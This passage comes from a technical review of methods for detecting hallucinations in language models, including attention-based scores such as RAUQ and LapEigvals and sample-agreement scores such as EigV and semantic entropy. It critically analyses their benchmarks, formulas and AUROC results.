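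The paper has no clean ablation of RAUQ without token probabilities. It describes RAUQ as relying on attention alone as α approaches 0, but the formula includes the first token's probability at any α. The closest substitute is the last row of the table, which starts from AttentionScore, with an average PRR of 0.069. Leaving out the prompt raised this to 0.101, and keeping only the selected heads raised it to 0.144. Choosing heads without labels therefore helps, but the resulting ranking is still weak.

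The selection rule may also be finding heads that always attend to the preceding token, rather than "uncertainty-aware" heads, because it would choose such a head whether or not the head responds to errors. In Llama-3.1 8B, it chose head 12 of layer 12 and head 28 of layer 13 for every input, both on translations and on questions about a passage. Choosing one head per layer using 100 labelled examples per task gave an average PRR within 0.001 of the rule's, so the rule does about as well as selection with those labels.

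For instruction-tuned models, the researchers raised α to 0.9, which reduces the carry-over's weight to 0.1, and replaced pᵢ with a confidence based on the entropy of the model's whole next-token distribution. On question answering, this version achieved a PRR of 0.490 for Llama-3.1 8B-Instruct and 0.406 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B. Average token entropy without attention achieved 0.458 and 0.399, respectively.

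RAUQ added only 0.3% to the time needed to generate an answer, compared with 450% for semantic entropy. Like all these scores, though, it can assign low uncertainty to wrong answers. The researchers read the 20 highest-scoring and 20 lowest-scoring answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They found that 95% of the highest-scoring answers were wrong, but so were half of the lowest-scoring ones, mostly because they repeated popular false beliefs.

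### Contradicted passages and closed-book errors

Attention might matter more when the prompt includes a text for the model to follow. *The Map of Misbelief* (Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez, 2025) tested this by separating two kinds of error. An extrinsic error contradicts what the model should have learned in training, as in closed-book question answering. An intrinsic error contradicts the text in the prompt or fills in something the text leaves out.

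The researchers tested for extrinsic errors with questions about Wikipedia articles and questions about things that don't exist, where the right response is to admit ignorance. For intrinsic errors, they used passages that don't contain the answer, passages that conflict with the real world, and passages that contradict themselves. They tested six instruction-tuned models. Besides standard RAUQ, they tried variants that replace attention to the previous token with average attention over the whole input or over all earlier tokens.

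Semantic entropy did best on the extrinsic errors, probably because a model that lacks a fact tends to give different answers each time. On the intrinsic errors, the attention variants did best and the sampling methods did poorly. The gap was large for Qwen-2.5-7B on the self-contradictory passages:

| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| RAUQ, attention over the input | 0.722 |
| RAUQ, attention over all earlier tokens | 0.722 |
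| RAUQ, attention to the previous token | 0.709 |
| Average log-probability (perplexity) | 0.504 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.469 |
| EigenScore | 0.469 |

Hajji and colleagues explain the result by how much attention the model pays to the supplied text. The formula makes this explanation unlikely. A token's attention weights add up to 1, so their average over m input tokens can't exceed 1/m. For a passage of 300 tokens, the multiplier in the recursion is at most 0.0033, and the carry-over all but disappears. What remains is cᵢ ≈ α pᵢ for every token except the first, which keeps c₁ = p₁. The score for an answer of N tokens is then approximately

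−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ + (1 − 1/N) log(1/α)

The first part is the negative average log-probability, which did no better than chance on these passages. The second part depends only on the answer's length. At α = 0.2 it is 0 for one token, 0.80 for two, 1.29 for five and 1.53 for twenty. The approximation fails only for tokens with probabilities of around 1% or less. So if the variants keep RAUQ's rule for the first token, most of the rise from 0.504 to 0.722 probably comes from longer answers being wrong more often. This would also explain why the input and all-token variants agree to three decimal places. The baselines don't include a simple token count, which would have shown whether this explanation is right.

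The comparison also favours the RAUQ variants because Hajji and colleagues tried nine values of α and kept the one with the highest AUROC on the same benchmarks they report, while the other scores had nothing to tune. For closed-book errors, they found that semantic entropy, which samples several answers, did better than any of the attention variants. This finding is more secure because it doesn't depend on α.

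### Eigenvalues of an attention map as features

The other route is to keep the heads separate and let labelled answers determine how much each one counts. LapEigvals, the method in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps*, treats each attention matrix A as a network in which the tokens are nodes and the weights are directed links. Its Laplacian is

L = D − A

where D is a diagonal matrix. Its i-th entry is the average attention that token i receives from itself and from all later tokens, that is, the average of column i on and below the diagonal.

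A is lower-triangular and D is diagonal, so L is lower-triangular too, and its eigenvalues are again its diagonal entries:

λᵢ = (average attention that token i receives) − A(i, i)

Unlike AttentionScore, λᵢ also uses the weights below the diagonal. The matrices P and Q from the attention entropy example have the same AttentionScore but different Laplacian eigenvalues:

| Token | Weight on itself | Average received in P | λ in P | Average received in Q | λ in Q |
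|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.55 | −0.45 | 0.80 | −0.20 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.40 | −0.10 | 0.17 | −0.33 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |

A token's eigenvalue is positive when later tokens attend to it more than it attends to itself. No tokens follow the last one, so its eigenvalue is always 0.

LapEigvals sorts the eigenvalues of each head and keeps the k largest. With k = 2, P contributes 0.05 and 0, and Q contributes 0 and −0.10. Sorting discards which token each eigenvalue came from. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads yields 102,400 numbers at k = 100. Principal component analysis compresses them to 512, and a logistic regression (the probe) turns these into a probability that the answer is wrong. The researchers trained the probe on part of each dataset and tested it on the rest, with correctness labels from OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini.

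Before training anything, they checked whether attention heads behave differently on right and wrong answers. For Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, the log determinant of the attention matrix, which AttentionScore averages, differed significantly in 80% of heads. The Laplacian eigenvalues differed significantly in 91%, but they were tested with ten values per head instead of one. Chance would give about 5%. The differences are widespread but not necessarily large. With about 8,000 answers, half of them wrong, a head with an AUROC of only 0.513 would pass the test. The test was also two-sided, so it counts both heads whose values are higher for wrong answers and heads whose values are lower, and these opposite differences would cancel in an average.

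The table shows AUROCs on the two closed-book datasets. The middle column is a probe trained on the log determinants of the separate heads.

| Questions | Model | AttentionScore | Probe on log determinants | LapEigvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.532 | 0.842 | 0.889 |
| TriviaQA | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.515 | 0.789 | 0.832 |
| TriviaQA | Phi-3.5 | 0.540 | 0.848 | 0.872 |
| Natural Questions | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.556 | 0.793 | 0.827 |
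| Natural Questions | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.546 | 0.690 | 0.693 |
| Natural Questions | Phi-3.5 | 0.594 | 0.815 | 0.826 |

AttentionScore and the probe in the middle column start from the same numbers, one per head, and differ only in how they weight them. AttentionScore uses equal weights, while the probe learns its weights from labels, which raises the AUROC by 0.14 to 0.31. Replacing the log determinants with Laplacian eigenvalues adds at most another 0.05, and some of that may come from trying five values of k and reporting the best.

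### Attention divergence and TOHA

van Dijk (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*, also trains a probe, but on a single number per head. The number measures how far a token's attention is from uniform, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For attention over T tokens with entropy H, it equals

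log T − H

The scale therefore runs opposite to attention entropy, with 0 for uniform attention. The method averages this number over the answer tokens for each head, and a logistic regression predicts from these averages whether the answer is correct. A penalty sets many heads' weights to zero. Training the regression requires correctness labels, which van Dijk obtained by matching answers to the reference answers.

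On held-out TriviaQA questions, the AUROC was 0.835 for Llama-3.2-3B, 0.846 for Qwen3-4B and 0.835 for Mistral-7B. On Llama-3.2-3B, LapEigvals has almost the same AUROC, and a probe on hidden states is slightly better than both, at 0.850.

A second comparison uses HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. With Mistral-7B, attention divergence had the highest AUROC, at 0.78. TOHA, a detector that Bazarova and colleagues introduced in 2025, was second with 0.71, followed by semantic entropy (0.70), EigenScore (0.68), perplexity (0.55) and LLM-Check (0.48). TOHA also treats attention matrices as networks, but summarises them by topological features, which describe how the tokens connect rather than how large each weight is.

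This table is weaker evidence than it looks. Van Dijk took every figure except his own from the TOHA paper, so the methods may not have been tested on the same questions, answers or correctness labels. The margins of error for attention divergence (0.02) and TOHA (0.08) also overlap. The probe was trained on labelled HotpotQA answers, whereas semantic entropy, EigenScore and perplexity use no labels.

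The results also leave the direction of the effect unclear. Van Dijk found that the most extreme concentration of attention was more common in wrong answers, although the method is based on the idea that concentrated attention goes with reliable knowledge and diffuse attention with uncertainty. Because a probe learns a separate sign for each attention head, it can fit either pattern, so its success supports neither account of why attention changes.

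### What the probe may have learned

Together, these results suggest that attention contains a usable signal that a fixed average discards. The best evidence is the comparison on the same log determinants, because only the weights changed. The log determinants help to predict correctness, but they may not measure doubt about the answer, because other things that vary with correctness also affect attention.

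A probe could reconstruct the length of the question and the answer from a handful of heads. A log determinant usually falls as a text grows longer, and attention divergence includes log T directly. For a head that puts nearly all its weight on the first token, the divergence depends on little besides length. For TriviaQA and Llama-3.2-3B, van Dijk tested the lengths of the prompt and the answer, the number of digits and the final punctuation mark, each as a separate score. All had AUROCs close to chance or slightly below it, so no single feature explains the result. A trained combination would have been a stricter control, since a probe can also exploit weak and reversed relationships.

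The type of question is harder to rule out. Van Dijk's probe reached an AUROC of 0.767 using only attention over the prompt, before the model had written anything, and 0.871 using attention during the answer. About 70% of the improvement over chance was therefore available from the question. Van Dijk suggests that ambiguous prompts cause some of the errors. A simpler possibility is that the probe learned which subjects or phrasings this model tends to get wrong on TriviaQA. That part of the signal would be the same for every answer to a question, so it would not help separate right answers from wrong ones to the same question.

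The signal also seems to be spread across many attention heads. When van Dijk removed the 50 heads with the largest weights and retrained the probe, the AUROC rose slightly, from 0.858 to 0.872. This fits poorly with RAUQ's premise that a few special heads respond to uncertainty. The signal could instead reflect a property such as subject or difficulty, which could affect many heads at once, but uncertainty spread across many heads would produce the same result.

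### Transfer to other questions

If a probe has learned patterns specific to one dataset, it should do worse on another. The RAUQ researchers tested this by training several detectors, first on the dataset each was tested on and then on all the other datasets instead. Two of the detectors use attention. Lookback Lens compares attention to the prompt with attention to the answer so far, and TAD learns how each token's reliability depends on earlier ones. The table gives PRRs for Llama-3.1 8B, with averages over ten datasets. RAUQ and sequence probability need no training, so their values don't change.

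| Score | TriviaQA, trained on it | TriviaQA, trained on the others | Average, same dataset | Average, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAD | 0.632 | 0.394 | 0.538 | 0.220 |
| Lookback Lens | 0.497 | 0.178 | 0.495 | 0.166 |
| RAUQ | 0.522 | 0.522 | 0.432 | 0.432 |
| Sequence probability | 0.527 | 0.527 | 0.368 | 0.368 |

TAD outperforms every method that doesn't use labels when it is trained on labels from the dataset it is tested on. When trained only on other datasets, both detectors score well below sequence probability. This is a severe test, because the other datasets include translation and summarization as well as question answering.

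LapEigvals was tested on an easier transfer, from one question-answering dataset to another. Its AUROC fell by about as much as those of the other attention probes, and all of them transferred poorly to or from TruthfulQA, which is small and unbalanced. Van Dijk didn't test transfer, but he compared the heads the probe selected and found no head common to all four datasets and no combination of layer and head common to all three models. A trained LapEigvals probe can't be used on a model with a different number of layers or heads. Someone who adopts a new model therefore has to collect graded answers and train the probe again.

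## Why agreement between samples does not show that an answer is right

EigV and EigenScore both treat disagreement between sampled answers as a sign of error. The reasoning behind them runs as follows:

1. A model that doesn't know an answer spreads its probability over several candidates, while a model that knows it concentrates on one.
2. Ten or twenty samples reveal the spread.
3. The similarity measure correctly identifies which samples agree.
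4. The eigenvalues combine the similarities into a number that rises with disagreement.
5. A high score therefore marks a question that the model is likely to get wrong.

Inference models and hidden states both misjudge some pairs of answers, but even a perfect similarity measure would not make agreement proof that an answer is right. EigV depends only on the similarity matrix, which records which answers agree, not which are true. With perfect similarities, EigV is 2 if nine samples are "Portugal" and one is "Spain", and it is still 2 if the counts are swapped. The score can find errors only if a model's answers vary more when it is wrong than when it is right. The algebra can't show whether this happens, because it depends on how models make mistakes.

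### Errors that the model repeats

A model that doesn't know the right answer can still give consistent answers, because it may have learned a wrong one. For example, LLaMA-7B gave the wrong answer "the detroit red wings" in every sample. Neither EigV nor EigenScore can distinguish such an error from a right answer given in every sample.

Suppose that a share c of a model's errors score like its right answers, and that the score separates the other errors from right answers with an AUROC of A. A randomly chosen error is of the repeated kind with probability c, and it then outranks a right answer half the time. The overall result is

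AUROC = c/2 + (1 − c)A

With c = 0.6 and A = 0.8, the AUROC is 0.62. Even a perfect ranking of the remaining errors would raise it only to 0.70. With A still at 0.8, the AUROC falls to 0.55 only when c reaches 0.83. Consistent errors can easily make a good score look weak, but they bring it near chance on their own only if they are the great majority of errors.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how well several scores detect each kind of error. They took the model's most likely answer and 15 further samples at temperature 0.5, and called an error consistent if all sixteen answers meant the same. For each model they then built one test set in which every error was consistent and another in which none was, with equal numbers of errors. They did not test EigV or EigenScore, but semantic entropy relies on the same kind of agreement. These are the AUROCs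 on TriviaQA:

| Model | Semantic entropy, consistent errors | Semantic entropy, other errors | Average log-probability, consistent errors | Average log-probability, other errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.52 | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.45 | 0.91 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.44 | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Mistral-12B | 0.45 | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

Semantic entropy detects errors that vary between samples very well, but it is no better than chance at detecting errors that repeat. Its AUROC on repeated errors is often slightly below 0.5, and it fell to 0.36 for Mistral on SciQ, a set of science questions. This would be expected if some right answers vary between samples, since they would then have higher entropy than any consistent error. The term c/2 in the formula, which assumes an AUROC of 0.5 on repeated errors, is therefore slightly too high. With 0.45 in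 place of 0.5, and 0.91 for the other errors, an even mixture of the two kinds gives an AUROC of 0.68.

For Llama and Mistral, token probabilities still carry some information when the samples agree. A model can repeat an answer without assigning its tokens very high probability, so *The DECK Taxonomy* sorts errors by both token confidence and agreement between samples.

The size of c on an ordinary benchmark is less clear. Tan and colleagues plot the number of errors for nine models, from Llama with 1 billion parameters to Qwen with 72 billion. Larger models make far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of consistent ones stays level or rises slightly, so c grows as models improve. If one model makes 100 consistent errors and 300 others, and a better model makes 100 of each, then with the AUROCs of 0.45 and 0.91, the overall AUROC falls from 0.80 to 0.68, even though the better model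 makes half as many errors.

The count also depends on the sampling settings. For an answer of one token, a temperature of 0.5 squares the probability of each candidate and rescales the results to add up to 1. If a wrong answer has a probability of 90% at temperature 1 and the only other candidate has 10%, the wrong answer's probability rises to 98.8%. The chance that all 15 samples repeat it rises from 21% to 83%. At a higher temperature, the samples would probably disagree on some of the errors that were consistent in this study.

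*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) reports the share of wrong answers that a model gave with high certainty, though for an unusual set of errors. The researchers chose questions that a model had repeatedly answered correctly, then put extra text in front of them. In one version, a child asks for help with a school project. In the other, two students take a test, and the text contains deliberate spelling mistakes. Some of the answers became wrong. For each of three certainty measures, including semantic entropy, the researchers set the cut-off that best separated wrong answers from right ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers still counted as certain.

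When Llama answered TriviaQA questions, 17% of the errors that semantic entropy rated as certain under either version of the extra text were common to both, compared with 3% for random sets of errors of the same size, so these errors are not just noise. The 10% to 40% range is not an estimate of c for a normal test, because the selection leaves out every question on which the model has learned a false answer. Many consistent errors probably come from those questions, so the share among all errors could be higher.

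Different models tend to repeat different mistakes. Among the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a consistent error, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6%. Tan and colleagues use this difference: they give the first model's answer to a second model and train a probe on the second model's hidden states. On consistent errors by Qwen2.5-7B on SciQ, a probe on the model's own hidden states had an AUROC of 0.825, and a probe on Llama-3.1-70B's had 0.874. Combining the two added only 0.005. *Uncovering Confident Failures* instead measures how much the answers of several similarly sized models disagree, which needs no labels.

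### Disagreement without error

Samples can also differ when nothing is wrong. The similarity measure may miss a paraphrase, or the question may have several right answers or more than one meaning.

Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, separated the last two cases from plain lack of knowledge by writing each question in three versions. Each set started from a question with several right answers, such as the names of the two main factions in the English Civil War. The first version adds enough detail to leave one right answer, and the second asks for any one of the right answers. The third removes a detail from the first version so that nobody can answer it without asking for clarification. For example, it might ask which language people speak "in that region" without saying which region is meant. Human annotators checked the questions and kept 539 sets of three.

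Five models answered, and GPT-5 graded the answers. On the ambiguous questions, a response counted as right only if the model asked for clarification, pointed out the ambiguity or declined to answer. The table gives the average prediction rejection ratio (PRR), for which chance is 0 and a perfect ranking is 1:

| Score | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, plus ambiguous questions | All three versions |
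|---|---|---|---|---|
| EigV | 0.580 | 0.420 | 0.427 | 0.392 |
| Degree score | 0.555 | 0.394 | 0.372 | 0.336 |
| Number of groups | 0.448 | 0.302 | 0.336 | 0.308 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| Sequence probability | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 | 0.415 |
| Confidence the model states | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |

All the scores perform worse when uncertainty has causes other than lack of knowledge, but none drops to chance. The performance of sequence probability falls about as much as that of EigV, so the problem isn't specific to sampling.

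A well-informed model looks uncertain when a question has several right answers. If the model knows five and gives each equally often, ten samples will contain about 4.5 different answers on average, and EigV will be about 4.5 if the similarity function treats them as different. Sequence probability also makes the model look uncertain, because each answer can have a probability of at most one fifth.

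The change in EigV's PRR varied widely between models. It fell from 0.786 to 0.305 for Llama-3.3-70B and from 0.468 to 0.220 for GPT-4.1, and these two models account for about nine tenths of the average drop. It fell by less than 0.07 for two smaller models and rose for Qwen-2.5-14B. Perhaps the stronger models can produce more of the right answers, so their samples vary more. But they made few errors (GPT-4.1 made only 28 on the single-answer questions and 44 on those with several right answers), so their PRRs are the least certain.

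Ambiguous questions caused the opposite failure. The models asked for clarification or declined to answer in at most 3.5% of cases. They usually picked one reading and answered with apparent confidence, so their uncertainty scores were lower than for ordinary wrong answers. Because the test counts nearly every answer to an ambiguous question as wrong, it partly measures how well a score identifies questions that need clarification, which is a different task from finding factual errors.

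An ambiguous question can also produce varied answers. Asked "Who won the championship in 2024?", a model might name the winner of a different sport each time, or interpret the question as being about football and name the same team in every sample. It might also interpret the question as being about football but name different teams because it doesn't know the winner. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) therefore argues that variation in answers can hide or exaggerate a question's ambiguity, and that one should look at the possible interpretations before generating any answers.

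Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, report a larger effect, with existing measures performing close to random on ambiguous data. The PRRs of around 0.4 in *Why Don't You Know?* are well above random, so the size of the effect seems to depend on how researchers build the questions and grade the answers. Knowing which questions are ambiguous may help correct the scores. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) combines uncertainty measures with an ambiguity signal and reports an AUROC of up to 0.904 on TriviaQA, but it does not show how to obtain that signal without any labels, which it leaves to future work.

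Scatter among right answers adds to the damage from consistent errors. Let s be the share of right answers that score like ordinary, scattered errors. Comparing the four possible kinds of pair gives

AUROC = ½ + (1 − c − s)(A − ½)

With c = 0.6 and A = 0.8 as before, an s of 0.2 lowers the AUROC from 0.62 to 0.56. The AUROC can therefore be near chance even when only a moderate share of errors repeat, if a moderate share of right answers also vary.

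### Ties, temperature and the number of samples

When a model answers most questions unanimously, many right and wrong answers tie at the lowest possible score. Suppose that 70% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones sit at this minimum, and that the score does not separate the rest. A random pair of one wrong and one right answer then falls into one of four cases:

| Wrong answer | Right answer | Share of pairs | Points | Contribution |
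|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above the minimum | At the minimum | 0.35 | 1 | 0.35 |
| At the minimum | At the minimum | 0.35 | ½ | 0.175 |
| Above the minimum | Above the minimum | 0.15 | ½ | 0.075 |
| At the minimum | Above the minimum | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |

If 70% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones are unanimous, and so tie at the minimum uncertainty, the AUROC is 0.60 when the measure ranks the remaining answers no better than chance. Under that condition, the AUROC is ½ plus half the difference between the two shares. Shares of 30% and 10% therefore also give 0.60, while 95% and 90% give 0.525. Ranking the remaining answers better has limited value when there are many ties. In the 70% and 50% example, a perfect ranking of those answers would raise the AUROC only to 0.675.

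More samples can break some of these ties. If the model gives its favourite answer a probability p, the chance that m samples all repeat it is pᵐ:

| Probability of the favourite answer | 5 samples | 10 samples | 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 0.1% | Below 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 0.999 | 99.5% | 99% | 98% |

Suppose a model gives its most likely answer a probability of 0.9 when that answer is wrong and 0.99 when it is right. A score that only records whether all the samples agree then has an AUROC of 0.68 with five samples, 0.78 with ten and 0.85 with twenty. But if the model gives its wrong answers a probability of 0.999, twenty samples are no better than five. Extra samples make the estimate of the model's distribution over answers more precise, so they can't help when that distribution is the same for wrong and right answers.

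Temperature affects ties even more. If each question has only two candidate answers of one token each, a temperature of 0.5 raises a probability of 0.9 to 0.988 and one of 0.99 to 0.9999. The AUROC with ten samples then drops from 0.78 to 0.56, although the model hasn't changed. At temperature 0, every question ties and the AUROC is 0.5. *INSIDE* used ten samples at temperature 0.5, so some tests of EigenScore may have many such ties.

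In this two-candidate case, temperature affects how many samples it takes to see which questions have the more even split, but not which questions those are. Longer answers are more complicated because temperature acts on every token, and a high temperature also leads the model to make mistakes on questions it could otherwise answer correctly. An AUROC near chance at one temperature therefore does not rule out a better result at another.

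### The clustering objection

Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) criticise this family of scores in *Position*, arguing that most uncertainty measures for language models are unsupervised clustering, which groups data without knowing the right labels. Semantic entropy clusters answers explicitly, while EigV follows the steps of spectral clustering but stops before assigning answers to groups. Its value works like the indices statisticians use to judge how well points separate into clusters, and these indices can be excellent even when the clusters correspond to nothing real.

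They exempt perplexity and other token-level measures, ensembles of separately trained models, and classifiers trained on correctness labels. They include scores based on asking the model whether its own answer is true, arguing that this tests how well the answer fits the model's existing beliefs. This is a looser sense of clustering, and the argument is most convincing for methods that compare samples.

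Chen, Da and colleagues compared the questions that different measures rate as most uncertain, using Qwen2.5-32B on QASC, a set of science questions. The top 10% by semantic entropy and the top 10% by EigV had a Jaccard similarity of 0.134, so the two lists shared about 24% of their questions. Two random lists would share 10%. The top 30% shared 42%, against 30% by chance. This is surprisingly little agreement for two measures of the same thing, though ties could explain part of it. If fewer than 30% of questions produced any disagreement between samples, both top-30% lists would include arbitrarily picked questions with unanimous answers.

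A measure that contains no facts can still be good evidence of whether an answer is right. Where most errors are guesses, the model gives different wrong answers in different samples, so disagreement marks errors reliably. Semantic entropy is also a clustering method by this account, yet it ranked answers well above chance in tests by Farquhar and colleagues, and did better still in tests by Tan and colleagues when the errors varied. Clustering alone therefore can't explain why a measure scores near 0.5. The score also depends on how the errors and right answers in that test vary across samples.

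Chen, Da and colleagues anticipate this reply. They say that a high AUROC comes mainly from easy cases, in which the model gives varying, wrong answers, while the most dangerous errors are stable and go undetected. They would judge a score by how many errors it catches while flagging fewer than 0.1% of right answers. The objection is hard to answer by that standard, because no cut-off can catch a consistent error without also flagging every unanimous right answer. The standard is also hard to apply, since a test with fewer than 1,000 right answers would allow none of them to be flagged. A useful ranking is enough to choose the most doubtful tenth of answers for human review, but agreement can't guarantee that every answer with a low score is right.

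They also consider the objection that uncertainty is meant to measure belief, so a model that firmly believes something false should get a low uncertainty score. They accept that belief differs from correctness, but reply that users need to know whether the answer is right, and that researchers already assume this when they evaluate these scores by AUROC against correctness.

### Agreement produced by a document

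Text in the prompt can also make samples agree. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search system finds documents related to the question and adds them to the prompt. *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG* (Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi, 2025) sets out five axioms for how an uncertainty score should change when the system adds a document. It assumes that the document is accurate.

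| Model's answer | Document | The score should |
|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | Supports the answer | Fall |
| Stays the same | Contradicts the answer | Rise |
| Changes from wrong to right | Supports the new answer | Fall |
| Changes from right to wrong | Contradicts the new answer | Rise |
| Stays the same | Has nothing to do with the question | Stay about the same |

The experiment used ten samples drawn at temperature 1 from Llama-2-chat 7B and Mistral-7B. On PopQA, which asks about lesser-known people and things, the average EigV for Llama was 4.25 without a document and 1.17 with one that contained the answer. But an irrelevant document also lowered it, to 2.28. For Mistral, the average was 1.08 with either kind of document.

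The scores mostly failed the two conditions that require them to rise. With Llama and a standard retrieval system, EigV fell from 2.56 to 1.41 on PopQA questions where adding the retrieved document changed a right answer to a wrong one. Semantic entropy fell from 4.19 to 3.41 in the same cases.

Part of the overall drop in EigV may come from the instructions, which limited answers to ten tokens when the prompt included a document and set no limit otherwise. Shorter answers leave less room for variation, so EigV could fall whatever the document contained. With irrelevant documents, EigV barely changed on the PopQA questions where Llama's answer stayed the same (2.27 before and 2.22 after), so the average fell mainly because of questions where the answer changed.

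Failing these conditions also doesn't imply a poor AUROC. The conditions compare the same question with and without a document, whereas AUROC compares different questions in the same setting. If a document halved every question's score, the score would fail both conditions that require a rise, but the ranking and the AUROC would stay the same. In the tests with retrieval, EigV had an AUROC between 0.62 and 0.70 for Llama, and semantic entropy reached 0.73 on TriviaQA despite failing the same two conditions. The analysis is a good reason not to compare scores across prompts with and without documents, but it is weaker evidence about ranking within one of these settings.

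Soudani and colleagues also propose a correction that multiplies the score by a factor based mainly on how well the document supports the model's new answer. The factor ranges from about 0.2 for full support to 1.2 for none. When support was measured with MiniCheck, a model trained to check claims against a text, the correction raised EigV's AUROC from 0.64 to 0.74 on Natural Questions, from 0.70 to 0.78 on TriviaQA and from 0.62 to 0.72 on PopQA. The comparison doesn't include MiniCheck alone, so it is unclear how much the agreement between samples still contributes. The correction can't be used in closed-book question answering, where there is no document.

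## How the design of a test moves the AUROC

EigV and EigenScore give each question one score, computed from the model's own samples. In a paired-label test, the benchmark supplies one right and one wrong answer to each question, and the model writes neither. The score doesn't depend on which of the two answers is being judged, so its AUROC is near 0.5 however well it tracks the model's uncertainty.

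### One right and one wrong answer per question

Take n questions, each with one right and one wrong answer, and a question-level score that equals uᵢ for both answers to question i. There are n² ways to pair a wrong answer with a right one. In n of these pairs both answers belong to the same question, so they tie and the pair earns half a point. The other pairs come in twos: the wrong answer to question i with the right answer to question j, and the wrong answer to j with the right answer to i. If uᵢ is larger than uⱼ, the first pair earns 1 point and the second earns 0. If uᵢ is smaller, it is the other way round, and if they are equal, each pair earns half a point. The two pairs always earn 1 point between them, so the total is

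n/2 + n(n − 1)/2 = n²/2

and the AUROC is exactly 0.5. This holds even for a score that perfectly predicts which questions the model would get wrong.

Aiersilan ran a paired-label test on three chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, with weights compressed to 4 bits so that the models fit on an 8 GB graphics card. Each of the four datasets had 400 items. One was TruthfulQA. HaluEval supplies a passage with each question, and a language model generated its answers. FEVER contains claims that Wikipedia supports or refutes, and a synthetic set contains statements about capitals, chemical symbols, authors and planets. For EigenScore, each model continued the prompt ten times, and the prompt did not include the supplied answer. A linear probe instead used the hidden state at the end of the supplied answer, after training on 70% of the items. These are the AUROCs:

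| Questions | Model | EigenScore | Attention entropy | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.433 | 0.603 | 0.914 |
| TruthfulQA | Mistral-7B | 0.525 | 0.581 | 0.904 |
| TruthfulQA | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.506 | 0.489 | 0.915 |
| HaluEval | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.529 | 0.941 | 0.998 |
| HaluEval | Mistral-7B | 0.439 | 0.902 | 0.998 |
| HaluEval | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.491 | 0.866 | 0.997 |
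| FEVER | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.518 | 0.686 | 0.955 |
| FEVER | Mistral-7B | 0.527 | 0.580 | 0.960 |
| FEVER | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.497 | 0.609 | 0.921 |
| Synthetic | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.518 | 0.639 | 1.000 |
| Synthetic | Mistral-7B | 0.528 | 0.774 | 0.998 |
| Synthetic | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.489 | 0.683 | 1.000 |

EigenScore's AUROC is between 0.433 and 0.529 in all twelve rows, while the linear probe's is between 0.904 and 1.000. Aiersilan attributes the gap to a mismatch between the protocol and what sampling methods measure, not to a limit of those methods, and expects their AUROC to rise when the model writes the answers and a grader marks them. The proof supports the mismatch explanation, but the experiment doesn't test whether the AUROC would rise under those conditions.

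If every pair had been complete and EigenScore had been computed once per question, all twelve values would be 0.500. Some are not, so at least one of these conditions failed. FEVER consists of single claims, not pairs, and the share of right answers reaches 51.3% in at least one dataset, whereas complete pairs would make it exactly 50%. The program may also have drawn new samples for each item, which would give two answers to the same question slightly different scores.

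The twelve values have a root-mean-square distance of 0.032 from 0.5. Chance would give 0.029 with 200 wrong and 200 right answers and unrelated scores. If most items were true pairs with new samples for each item, the two scores for a question should be correlated, and a correlation of one half would reduce the expected distance to 0.020. This suggests that either many items had no partner or this version of EigenScore changed almost at random from one set of samples to the next, but twelve values are too few to decide.

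Aiersilan also tested self-consistency, which measures how much five completions agree. The version that counts identical strings had an AUROC of exactly 0.500 in six of the twelve rows because completions of up to 64 tokens are rarely identical, so nearly every item received the same score.

Some of the probe's results also call for caution. The synthetic set draws on 78 facts, which make 156 true and false items, so a set of 400 must repeat or reword items. If the same item appeared in both the training and test parts, an AUROC of 1.000 could result from memorisation.

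*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) compared 22 detectors on Llama-3.3-70B. EigenScore had an AUROC of 0.50 on HaluEval and on a medical set built in the same way, and 0.59 on TruthfulQA. It also scored 0.50 on RAGTruth, which the paper classes as live generation because the prompt contains no ready-made answer. But RAGTruth's human labels belong to texts that six other models wrote, and Agnimo and colleagues point out that new responses would no longer match those labels. Samples from Llama-3.3-70B reflect that model's uncertainty, not that of the model that wrote the labelled text. The RAGTruth result is therefore not a fair test of EigenScore, though it carries some information because the score could still pick out questions that are hard for every model.

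### Attention entropy and the form of the answer

Attention scores depend on the supplied answer, so the proof does not apply to them. Aiersilan computed the attention entropy of the answer's last token, averaged over heads, at the first, middle and last layers, and reported the best of the three. On HaluEval the first layer was always best, with an AUROC of 0.866 to 0.941 and higher entropy for wrong answers. On the other datasets the AUROC was 0.489 to 0.774. Only HaluEval supplies a passage, and Aiersilan attributes the difference to attention concentrating on the relevant part of the passage when the passage supports the answer.

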